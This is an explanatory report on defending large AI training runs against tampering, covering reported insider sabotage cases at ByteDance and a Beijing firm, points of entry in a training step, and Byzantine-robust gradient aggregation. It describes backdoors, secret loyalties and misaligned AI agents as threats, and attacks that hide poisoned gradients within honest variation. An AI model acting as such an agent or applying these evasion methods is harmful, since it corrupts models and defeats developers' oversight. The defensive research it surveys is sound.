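# Protecting large AI training runs from tampering by insiders and compromised machines

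## How a large training run works and where it can be tampered with

A developer trains a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. A training run is this entire computation, from the first random weights to the final saved copy. The largest runs use thousands of processors for weeks or months. They take in text from much of the public internet and depend on software that many people inside and outside the company can change. Anyone who controls any of the processors, data or software may be able to make the model worse or plant behaviour in it without the developer knowing.

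Researchers have developed three kinds of technical defence against tampering. Robust aggregation rules combine the machines' results in a way that tolerates a malicious minority. Other training methods limit the effect of planted data. A third group of techniques lets a developer or an outsider check that the recorded computation is the one that ran.

### Two cases from China

The best-known case of insider tampering happened at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported that ByteDance had confirmed dismissing an intern that August for interfering with its model training. Rumours on Chinese social media had put the damage at tens of millions of dollars and 8,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI models). ByteDance called those figures "seriously exaggerated" and denied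 any effect on its online business, commercial projects or large models.

The company gave more detail in an internal notice of 5 November 2024, which the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅) quoted in *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026). According to the notice, the intern had written and altered code in June and July to attack a research team's training jobs, because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. ByteDance then sued him in Beijing, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, as TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, reported at the time. The intern had repeatedly denied involvement.

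The first court to rule ordered the intern, Tian Keyu, to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Phoenix news site. Bloomberg's reporters read the ruling and found that he also forfeits all his wages, according to an earlier 凤凰网科技 article, *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as his three years' wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so the forfeiture may be part of that sum. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

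What Tian did is still disputed. On a podcast that month, he admitted using a program written with ChatGPT to stall or stop another intern's jobs about five times over some ten days. He said he did it because that intern had been shutting down other people's programs, and that he never touched anyone else's experiments. Less than 13 hours later, five named former colleagues vouched for a public statement that alleged much more extensive tampering, which 虎嗅 recounts. By the colleagues' account, the tampering lasted from March to July 2024. They allege that Tian first targeted an image project that used fewer than 100 GPUs, mixing random noise into the weights of a component the project borrowed. They say he then moved on to Goku, a video model that used far more hardware, and altered the cluster's copy of PyTorch, a standard open-source library for training neural networks, so that crashes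 and bad numbers looked like chance faults.

At the worst point, the colleagues write, the Goku runs could not last three hours, and staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked shifts around the clock to find the cause. Tian sat in the debugging meetings and changed his code in response to what he heard. On 30 July, someone happened to notice altered code on one machine, and its login records showed only the machine's owner and Tian.

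This is one side's account, and neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to it when 凤凰网科技 went to press. The outlet looked into three of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku project, which supports their claim to have been there but does not confirm the rest of their account. Even Tian's own version should concern a developer, because in it an intern could stop a colleague's training jobs whenever he liked.

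IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes a cruder case from the Beijing courts. An engineer surnamed Wang worked in a department that had moved its files to a new cluster. The company had told staff that they no longer had permission to use the old one, but Wang's login still worked. On 3 September 2024 he looked there for his own department's folder and couldn't find it, so he opened the games department's folder, entered a command to delete everything inside, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before the operations staff traced it to his computer. It affected about 89 terabytes, including 3D-generation models and their training data. Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and lost his appeal on 26 June 2026.

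### One training step

Following one real configuration through a single training step shows what such people can reach. This section uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published an unusually full account of its training, though the model dates from 2024 and is a long way behind today's best. It has 405 billion weights, and Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 processors to train it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the full run took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8×10²⁵, operations.

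The run consists of one short cycle, which the machines repeated about a million times.

1. A program called the data loader draws a batch of examples, in an order that depends on a random seed. For most of the Llama run a batch held about 16 million tokens.
2. Each worker passes its share of the batch through the model and measures the error, which engineers call the loss. It then works backwards through the model to find, for every weight, how much a small change would raise or lower the loss. This list of numbers is the gradient.
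3. The workers exchange their gradients over the network and average them: g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n. A plain average puts no limit on how far any one gᵢ can pull the result.
4. The optimizer changes the weights. In its simplest form the rule is w ← w − ηg, where η is a small step size. Llama's optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square, and applies w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero (a further term, which slightly shrinks the weights, is left out here). These running averages are the optimizer state. They carry the influence of one step into the steps that follow.
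5. At intervals the machines save a checkpoint, a file with the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data. After a crash the run reloads the latest one and continues.

Large training runs crash routinely. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to the Llama paper as cited by 虎嗅. A few extra failures caused by an attacker would attract little notice among so many accidental ones, which is how the alleged Goku tampering could have been mistaken for bad luck. Because crashes keep sending the run back to its checkpoints, a doctored checkpoint would also soon be loaded into the live model without the attacker having to force a restart.

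Each "worker" in step 2 has to be made up of many processors. At two bytes each, Llama's weights fill 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so Meta divided the work in three ways at once.

In tensor parallelism, several processors split the arithmetic inside each layer of the model. Each processor holds a slice of the layer's matrices, and the processors swap partial results many times per step. Llama's training used groups of eight processors, with each group inside a single server, because this traffic needs the fastest connections.

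In pipeline parallelism, different groups of processors hold different layers of the model. The first group computes the early layers and passes its output to the next group. Llama's training used 16 such stages.

In data parallelism, the cluster holds several complete copies of the model. Each copy works on a different part of the batch, and step 3 averages the gradients across copies. For the main part of its run, Llama had 128 copies, each spread across 8 × 16 = 128 processors, for a total of 16,384. Because 128 processors jointly compute each gradient that enters the average, one bad processor can spoil the contribution of the other 127.

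### Points of entry

An attacker can interfere at any stage of this cycle, as well as before or after it. The table lists the main points where tampering is possible and the people or programs that would normally have access to each.

| Point of entry | What an attacker could do there | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add, remove or reword examples | Anyone who publishes on pages that the developer collects; data suppliers; engineers; AI agents that write or filter data |
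| Code and settings | Alter the loss, the random seed, the sampling order or a shared library | Engineers; AI coding agents; suppliers of software; an intruder with an engineer's password |
| A worker | Send false gradients or false partial results | The cloud operator; suppliers of chips and firmware; engineers with administrator rights |
| The network | Change or delay messages between workers | The cloud operator; suppliers of network equipment; an intruder inside the cluster |
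| Optimizer state | Distort the running averages, and so the later updates | Whoever controls a worker or can write to checkpoint storage |
| Checkpoints | Edit the weights before the run reloads them | Engineers; the cloud operator; an intruder with access to storage |
| Final weights | Retrain, edit or swap the model after the run | Engineers who deploy it; AI agents with the same access; an intruder |

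Executives do not appear in the table because they rarely log in to a cluster. They can still affect every row by telling one person to make a change and another to approve it. A check offers no protection against an executive if its results go only to that executive. A similar problem arises with the cloud operator, which owns the machines on which most checks would run.

An AI agent that writes training code has roughly the same access as an engineer. It may misuse that access because an outsider has steered it or because it has goals of its own. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, lists misaligned AI agents as one of four main threats, along with nation states, insiders and terrorist organisations.

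They also judge planted data to be the main route of attack and give the others lower priority. That seems right for outsiders, since publishing a web page is far easier than breaking into a cluster. But people who already have access have little need to go through the data, and the Chinese cases involved other routes. Wang went straight to stored files. Tian's former colleagues accuse him of tampering with code and with a borrowed component, while he admits only to stopping jobs.

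The colleagues also describe something close to the last row of the table. In the same months, Tian was responsible for an image generator that trained on more than a thousand GPUs, and he gave the team what he said was its latest version to test. They say it was actually PixArt, an open-source model. If so, the team spent months judging the training run's progress by a model that the run had not produced.

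### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks by aim into sabotage, which makes the model worse or the run slower, and subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker while it appears normal. Wang's deletion was sabotage, and so was everything ByteDance accused Tian of doing to other people's training jobs.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish several grades of subversion. The mildest is a general political slant, which worries them least because ordinary tests would probably reveal it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write insecure code whenever its input contains a certain phrase, and good code otherwise. A secret loyalty is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group in any situation, with no trigger needed. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of early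 2026 were not yet capable of scheming for somebody in this way, but expected that this might change soon.

They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because a damaged model does badly on tests. That is true of heavy damage, but if the colleagues' account is accurate, the Goku team knew for months that something was wrong and still could not tell whether the cause was malice or faulty equipment. A more patient saboteur could make a model only a few per cent worse, and the developer would have no model from an untampered run to compare it with.

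Subversion is harder to find. A reviewer may come across a malicious line of code in its file, but the effect of planted data is spread across billions of weights that nobody can read one by one. Experimenters have planted backdoors with only 250 documents. The developer's own tests will miss a backdoor unless one happens to contain the trigger.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

Many of the methods for checking a run depend on cryptographic hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

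Tian's colleagues at ByteDance allege that he replaced library files on the cluster and then set their modification dates back to the old values. Anyone with administrator rights can reset a date, but he could not have given the altered files their original hashes. If the team had compared the hashes of the library files on every machine with those of a clean copy each night, it would have found the altered files by the next morning, provided the comparison ran on a machine he could not edit.

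A commitment is a hash that somebody publishes in advance. A developer who publishes the hash of its training code today is committed to that code without having shown it to anyone. If it gives the code to an inspector next year, the inspector hashes it and checks whether the two hashes match. When the data are easy to guess, the developer adds a secret random number before hashing, so that an outsider can't discover the data by hashing guesses until one matches.

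With a single hash over a huge collection, the inspector needs the whole collection to check one item. A Merkle root solves this. The developer hashes every item separately, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash remains. This is the root, and it commits the developer to every item. To show that a document belongs to the collection, the developer supplies the document and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the inspector recomputes the path to the root. The number of levels grows very slowly with the size of the collection. A billion documents need only 30, so the proof supplied with a document is less than a kilobyte.

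All three tools show that something has not changed, but not whether it was clean to begin with. If a developer commits to a dataset that is already poisoned, the dataset will pass every later check.

It therefore helps to ask the same three questions about every defence: which points of entry it covers, what resources it takes, and whom it still requires one to trust. The nightly comparison of library files covers one kind of code on the machines' disks, and does nothing about planted data or a doctored checkpoint. It takes a few minutes of computing. It requires trust in whoever supplied the clean copy and whoever runs the comparison, who may well be one of the engineers it is meant to guard against.

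## Combining updates so that a malicious minority cannot control them

When the workers average their gradients, an attacker who controls just one of them can decide the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, gave a proof that takes one line. Suppose that n workers send gradients g₁ to gₙ, and that the attacker controls the last one, can read what the others have sent and wants the average to equal some vector U. He sends

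gₙ = nU − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ₋₁).

An attacker who can read the other workers' gradients can send one that cancels them and makes the average exactly U, any vector the attacker chooses. Weighted averages fail in the same way, as long as every worker has some weight. An attacker who can't read the other gradients can't set the average exactly, but can still move it arbitrarily far by sending large enough numbers.

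Engineers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or fault, possibly in coordination with others. The term comes from distributed computing.

A toy case with ten workers and a single weight is enough to compare most of the robust aggregation rules. Eight honest workers report gradients of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. These gradients differ because each worker saw different examples, and this variation is called the honest spread. Two Byzantine workers both report −9. The mean of all ten is −1.0, so the optimizer moves the weight in the wrong direction.

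### Medians and trimmed means

The simplest fix is to use the median of the reported values for each weight separately. In this example the median is 0.95, halfway between the fifth and sixth values in order. The trimmed mean sorts the values for each weight, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2f, where f is the number of Byzantine workers the method must tolerate. With f = 2, it drops both attackers' values along with the 1.2 and one 1.1, and the other six values also average 0.95. Both results would be the same if the attackers sent −9,000 instead.

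The median and the trimmed mean both work as long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that the trimmed mean's error shrinks at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, as the workers see more data. The median's error shrinks slightly more slowly, but the median needs weaker assumptions.

Small errors in individual weights can add up to a large error across a model. If the attackers cause an error of 0.05 in each of a million weights, the error in the combined gradient has length 0.05 × √1,000,000 = 50.

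### Comparing whole gradients

Other rules treat each worker's gradient as a point in d-dimensional space, where d is the number of weights. The geometric median is the point v with the smallest total distance to all the gradients, Σ‖v − gᵢ‖. With a single weight, it is the ordinary median. Because the distances are not squared, a faraway gradient has no more influence on v than a nearby one.

No formula gives the geometric median, so programs approximate it in steps. They start from a guess v, weight each worker's update gᵢ by 1/max(ν, ‖v − gᵢ‖), take the weighted average as the new v, and repeat. The tiny constant ν prevents division by zero. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) analyses a smoothed version of this procedure, and *FedSECA* (2024) reports experiments that ran it for only three rounds.

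Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks out one worker's gradient and discards the rest. It gives every gradient a score, the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 gradients gⱼ closest to gᵢ.

Krum selects the gradient with the lowest score. In the toy case, each score covers a gradient's six nearest neighbours. A worker that reported 1.0 scores 0.08 and a worker that reported −9 scores about 492, so Krum returns 1.0. If the score covered every gradient instead of only near neighbours, one attacker could send a remote vector that shifts the centre of the whole group, and an accomplice could submit a vector at the new centre and have it selected.

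Krum requires 2f + 2 < n and takes about n²d operations, since it compares every pair of updates. The original proof also assumes that the honest workers' gradients are fairly close to one another. With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, the true gradient must be more than six times as long as the typical error in an honest worker's gradient.

Relying on one worker wastes the others' work, so practitioners usually prefer Multi-Krum, which averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. With m = 8 it returns exactly 1.0 in the toy case. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) contains the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. A rule's robustness coefficient κ is the squared distance between its output and the honest mean, divided by the honest variance, under the worst possible attack. For ten workers, two of them Byzantine, the paper's formulas put κ between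 1 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum. These ranges overlap, so the proof does not show which rule is safer in the worst case at that size.

These rules can do damage even when nobody is attacking. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes an experiment in which 16 honest workers trained a model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Half the examples were one digit, a quarter were another, and so on. With Krum, the median or the geometric median, accuracy stopped at about 75%, the share of the two most common digits, because gradients from the rare digits always looked like outliers. Text also contains many kinds of rare material, so a developer who used one of these rules to train a language model might find that the model never learned them.

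### Clipping, momentum and mixing

The same researchers proposed centred clipping, which keeps every worker's contribution but limits its length. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the result of the previous step, and computes

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖).

Centred clipping counts a gradient in full if it is within distance τ of v. Otherwise, it shortens the gradient's difference from v to length τ. If v starts at 1.0 and τ is 0.5 in the toy case, the honest differences cancel, each attacker contributes −0.5, and the result is 1.0 − 1.0/10 = 0.9. That is a little worse than the median's 0.95, but centred clipping lost nothing in the unbalanced digit test. It takes about nd operations, roughly the same as averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that it works when at most 10% of workers are Byzantine, but their error bound includes a constant of 4,000,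 which they did not try to reduce, so the case for using it rests mainly on experiments.

Combining centred clipping with worker momentum is meant to counter an attacker who sends a small push in the same direction at every step, hidden within the normal variation between honest workers. Each worker sends a running average of its own gradients, m ← (1 − β)g + βm, instead of the latest one. With β = 0.9, this covers roughly the last ten steps. Averaging partly cancels the random differences between honest workers but not a steady push, which becomes easier to see. The method depends on the same workers staying Byzantine (faulty or malicious) throughout. In tests with 25 workers training a small image classifier, five of them Byzantine under most attacks and eleven under one, centred clipping with momentum did best almost every time.

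All the rules work less well when honest workers hold different kinds of data, because an honest worker with unusual data resembles an attacker. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds a preliminary step called nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest gradients, itself included, and then applies any of the other rules. In the toy case, each honest gradient's eight nearest are the eight honest ones, so every honest value becomes 1.0. The attackers' values become −1.54, and the median is exactly 1.0. The method tolerates any Byzantine minority and takes about n²d operations.

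Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. Without attackers, the model reached 98% accuracy. Under the worst of five attacks, mixing raised Krum's accuracy from 10% to 70%, the median's from 19% to 75%, the trimmed mean's from 27% to 79% and the geometric median's from 58% to 75%. Their theorem bounds the coefficient after mixing by 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1), where κ is the coefficient before mixing. With four Byzantine workers in 17, this bound is larger than κ, so the theorem doesn't explain the improvement. It guarantees a gain only when attackers are much rarer.

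### Strong guarantees and spectral filtering

The coefficient κ compares a rule's error with the total honest spread, added up over all weights. A stronger guarantee uses only the direction in which the honest gradients vary most:

‖output − honest mean‖ ≤ β · √(largest honest variance in any direction).

The best rules achieve a β (unrelated to the momentum setting) of order √ε, where ε is the corrupted fraction, regardless of how many weights the model has. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) reach this rate in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* and point out that, under the same assumptions, the median and trimmed mean can do no better than √(εd), where d is the number of weights. For a model with 405 billion weights, the extra factor of √d is about 640,000.

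That comparison exaggerates the difference in a single training step. A hundred honest gradients can vary in at most 99 independent directions, so their total spread is at most √99, or about ten, times their spread in the widest direction. Allouah and colleagues' bounds for the median do not grow with d. With a hundred workers, the median's disadvantage, measured against the gradients the workers actually sent, is therefore closer to a factor of ten than 640,000, ignoring constants.

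Spectral filtering is the usual way to get a strong guarantee. If a few attackers are to move the mean a long way, they have to pull together in some direction, and this makes the variance in that direction conspicuously large. In the toy case it goes from 0.015 to 16. The filter exploits this in a loop:

1. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, which is the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
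2. Measure how far each gradient lies from the mean along that direction.
3. Remove each gradient with a probability equal to its distance divided by the largest distance.
4. Repeat until the largest variance falls below a threshold, then average what is left.

On the first pass through the toy case, both attackers' values are 8 from the mean, and the filter is certain to remove them. The honest values are about 2 from the mean, so each has roughly a one in four chance of being removed too. Losing a few honest gradients at random does little harm to the mean.

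The basic filter has two practical problems. The covariance matrix has d² entries, or 1.6×10²³ for a 405-billion-weight model, and someone has to set the threshold without knowing the honest variance. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) addresses both with RandEigen, presented there as the first rule to combine a strong bound with a running time close to nd. RandEigen first multiplies the gradients by a random matrix that roughly preserves distances while shrinking each gradient to about 100 × ln d numbers, or about 1,900 for a model with 134 million weights. It then looks for the direction of greatest variance in this smaller space. It needs no threshold because it stops when the largest variance stops changing much. It also stops after 2nε passes or once a fraction 5ε of the gradients has been removed. Finally, it averages the remaining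 gradients at full size.

The proven bound is much looser than the ideal one. It holds for ε up to 1/12, with β = √20 × (2/ε + 2). This β is 116 when ε is 1/12 and rises to about 900 when only 1% of workers are corrupt, whereas an ideal β would shrink as corrupt workers became rarer. The growth surely comes from the method of proof and not the rule's real behaviour, but it means the theorem gives a developer little practical assurance.

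| Rule | Byzantine share covered by the proof | Approximate cost per step | Result in the toy case (honest mean 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None | nd | −1.0 |
| Median | Under half | nd | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | Under half | nd log n | 0.95 |
| Geometric median | Under half | nd per round | 0.95 |
| Krum | Just under half (2f + 2 < n) | n²d | 1.0 |
| Centred clipping | Up to 10% | nd | 0.9 |
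| Mixing, then median | Under half | n²d | 1.0 |
| RandEigen | Up to 1/12 | nd, times logarithmic factors | Both attackers removed on the first pass |

### Tests, including language models

Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen in two settings, with up to 20% of participants malicious. In the first, 100 participants trained small image classifiers of about 262,000 weights for 100 steps. In the second, 20 participants fine-tuned BERT, an older language model with about 134 million weights, for 20 steps to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

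The hardest attack was HiDRA, which two of the same researchers had helped to design against earlier spectral filters. Those filters process 1,000 weights at a time to save memory, and HiDRA exploits this splitting and their fixed threshold. On MNIST, HiDRA cut accuracy from 94.5% to 10% with or without two older filters, but accuracy with RandEigen was 93.4%. On BERT, accuracy under HiDRA was 45% with plain averaging, 44% and 47% with the older filters, and 92.7% with RandEigen. RandEigen also reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack on BERT from 100% to 6.6%. Without any attack, RandEigen lowered BERT's accuracy by about two percentage points. It kept working until about a third of the participants were malicious.

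However, HiDRA was built to beat other filters, so these results do not show how well RandEigen would resist an attacker who had studied it. Lee and colleagues exclude attacks that bias each step only slightly.

RandEigen took about 2 seconds to combine one step's gradients, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for the older filters and 0.01 seconds for a plain average. The times for BERT and the image classifiers were similar, even though a full set of BERT gradients holds about a hundred times as many numbers, so these times are a poor guide to how long a larger model would take. The older filters could probably be made faster, because when there are far fewer workers than weights, standard linear algebra can find the leading direction from an n × n table of dot products between gradients, with roughly as much computation as Krum.

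Newer models have been studied less. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) used models from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 families to sort news stories and questions by topic. The text-only Llama-3.2 models have about 1 and 3 billion weights. Participants used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them, and sent only these additions to the server. The server used a neural network, rather than a fixed formula, to look for updates inconsistent with the rest of the group and with earlier checkpoints. Accuracy was 1.2% higher than with existing defences, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 13% lower.

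These are small adjustments to models that others had already trained, so they provide little evidence about training a model with hundreds of billions of weights from scratch.

### The setting these rules assume

Nearly all of this research assumes federated learning, in which participants such as phones or hospitals keep their data, train on it locally and send updates to a trusted server that combines them. An AI developer owns the data and can shuffle it, which helps the defense because honest gradients should then resemble each other more closely than they do between hospitals. But the developer also splits each copy of the model across many machines, which makes defense harder because it changes what counts as a worker.

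Two papers study settings closer to the developer's. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025) considers a server that owns all the data and gives each portion to several workers. Because the workers' portions overlap, honest gradients lie closer together and a robust rule works better. However, sending every example to two workers doubles the gradient computation. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the server keeps a small, vetted dataset, computes a reference direction from it and pulls each worker's update towards that direction. In tests on image data, this held up even with a high proportion of malicious workers, which is impossible for a rule that only compares workers with each other. A developer could easily set aside such a dataset, provided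 it trusted whoever vetted it.

Robust aggregation protects against false gradients from a minority of workers. If Tian's former colleagues are right that he altered the cluster's own copy of PyTorch, every worker that loaded it could have produced false gradients at the same time, leaving no honest majority to rely on. Robust aggregation also doesn't protect against whoever runs the step that combines the updates.

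*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) removes the trusted server. Small, randomly chosen committees count how many participants hold a value below some number, without seeing the individual values. They then raise or lower the number and count again, getting closer to the median each time. The method tolerates just under a quarter of participants being Byzantine and was tested with up to a million participants. It suits participants who are independent of each other, but in a company's cluster, an insider with administrator rights on every machine would control all the committees.

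## What robust aggregation cannot prevent

Robust aggregation limits how far a malicious minority can move the combined gradient, but no aggregation rule can stop the minority from moving it a little. Researchers have built attacks that exploit this remaining influence.

### Limits that apply to every rule

No rule that only compares the workers' gradients with each other can work once half of the workers are Byzantine. Suppose five workers report 1 and five report −1. The server receives the same ten numbers whichever group is honest, so its estimate will be wrong by at least 1 in one of the two cases. If the groups report a million and minus a million, the error will be at least a million, so it has no upper limit.

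With fewer attackers the error is limited but can't reach zero. In the paper that introduced mixing, Allouah and colleagues proved that every rule's robustness coefficient κ, its worst squared error relative to the honest variance, is at least f/(n − 2f).

An example with ten workers, two of them attackers, shows why. Suppose eight workers report 0 and two report 1. If the attackers are the two that reported 1, the honest workers all agree, so their variance is zero and a rule with any finite κ must return exactly 0. But the attackers could instead be two of the workers that reported 0. The honest values would then be six 0s and two 1s, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The rule would still return 0, so its squared error would be 0.0625, a third of the variance, which matches the formula's 2/6.

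The trimmed mean comes fairly close to this floor, and its κ shrinks as attackers become rarer. For Krum, the median and the geometric median, κ stays roughly constant however rare attackers are, partly because the middle of a lopsided set differs from its mean even without an attack. Mixing the gradients before aggregating them fixes the problem.

### Honest workers with different data

The floor matters more when honest workers hold different kinds of data. A worker that sends an unusual gradient may be an attacker, or it may be the only one with a rare kind of example, and the server can't tell which. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses this ambiguity to derive a limit that holds however long training runs. The squared length of the final gradient, which would be zero at a perfect solution, can't be guaranteed to fall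 below something of order δζ², where δ is the Byzantine share and ζ² is the variance between honest workers' gradients.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found a more exact form. They describe the differences between honest workers with two numbers, G and B:

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²,

where gᵢ is an honest worker's gradient over all its data and ḡ is the honest mean. G measures the disagreement that remains when the mean gradient is zero, and B measures how fast disagreement grows with the size of the gradient. An algorithm can guarantee a result for every set of workers within these limits only if

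f/n < 1/(2 + B²),

and even then its final loss may exceed the best possible loss by

(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²,

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The matching floor for the squared gradient is the same expression with 1/4 in place of 1/8μ.

The fraction of Byzantine workers at which robust aggregation breaks down is the usual one half when B is 0 and one third when B is 1. The error rises steeply as the fraction approaches this limit. With ten workers and B = 1, the lower bound on the squared gradient is G²/8 if two workers are Byzantine and 3G²/4 if three are. If four are Byzantine, there is no guarantee.

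The proof uses three groups of workers. One group of f workers has data that favour some distant value z for the weights, another group of f has data that favour zero just as strongly, and the remaining n − 2f have data that favour zero only weakly. Either group of f could be the attackers, and the server receives identical messages in both cases, so any weights it chooses will be badly wrong in at least one. A larger B allows the remaining workers' data to favour zero even more weakly, so an honest majority may have almost no influence on the outcome.

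Allouah and colleagues also observed an early breaking point in practice. They gave each of ten honest workers images of a single MNIST digit, then added between one and nine Byzantine workers that reversed the sign of their gradients. Mixing followed by Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or the geometric median failed whenever Byzantine workers made up more than a quarter of the total.

Karimireddy and colleagues found that the floor disappears for models large enough to fit every honest worker's data perfectly, because all the honest gradients then vanish at the same point and G is zero. This probably doesn't help much with language models, since no model can predict every next word in its training text. An AI developer can more simply shuffle the data so that every worker draws from the same pool. But the workers still see different batches, and an attacker can hide tampered gradients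 within the random variation between batches.

### Hiding inside the honest spread

In the ten-worker example from the previous section, eight honest workers report gradients between 0.8 and 1.2 for a single weight, with a mean of 1.0. Two attackers who both reported −9 pulled the median and the trimmed mean to 0.95. If they both report 0.8 instead, the same value as one of the honest workers, the median and the trimmed mean are still 0.95. The attackers can therefore shift the result just as far without reporting an outlier.

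Nothing in the ten numbers looks abnormal. The variance rises only from 0.015 to 0.018, compared with 16 when the attackers sent −9, so a spectral filter would be unlikely to remove anyone. Krum returns 0.9, which is worse than the median. A plain average gives 0.96, which is closer to the true value than any of them.

In what Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack, Byzantine workers copy an honest worker. They tested it on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, after sorting the images so that different workers held different digits. Accuracy was 93% with a plain average, 92% with centred clipping, 79% with the geometric median, 64% with the median and 37% with Krum. When all the workers drew from the same mixture of digits, accuracy stayed above 90% with every rule.

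An attacker can do more damage by calculating how far from the mean its values can safely go. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, February 2019) describes the method. Suppose that 24 of 50 workers are malicious. To control the median they need a majority of 26, so they need two honest workers whose values lie further out than their own. In a normal distribution, about 4% of values, or two in 50, lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The attackers therefore all send the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations, calculated separately for each weight. They can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the honest gradients that their own machines compute, so they don't need to spy on other workers.

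Baruch and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with 51 workers. About a fifth of the workers were malicious, and they shifted every parameter by just one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The attack cut that figure by 66% with Krum, by 45% with the trimmed mean and by 52% with Bulyan, a rule that combines the two. With a plain average it fell by only 28%, because the honest workers diluted the attack. Developers still can't go back to plain averaging, because it lets a single attacker control the result.

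A month later, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) pointed out in *Fall of Empires* that earlier proofs bounded the wrong quantity, the distance between the combined gradient and the true one. To reduce the loss, the combined gradient has to point in roughly the right direction, and when the true gradient is short, a vector can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

This becomes a problem as training goes on, because the mean gradient shrinks while the variation between batches remains. In the ten-worker example, suppose the true gradient has fallen to 0.05 and the spread among honest workers is unchanged. Two attackers who match the lowest honest value still lower the median by 0.05, to zero, so the weight stops updating. If the true gradient falls further, the weight moves the wrong way.

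In inner-product manipulation, an attack described by Xie and colleagues, attackers send the mean of the honest workers' gradients multiplied by a negative number. Large multiples defeat the median and small ones defeat Krum, which favours gradients that lie close together. In one example, six honest workers report values from 0 to 0.5, three attackers all report −0.1, and Krum selects −0.1. The attack also worked in tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, but 12 were attackers in the test of the median and 11 in the test of Krum, close to the most that either rule is supposed to tolerate.

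### Small pushes that add up

An error of 0.05 in one step does little harm by itself. Over 1,000 steps, errors of this size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically adding up to about 1.6, but errors that always point the same way would add up to 50.

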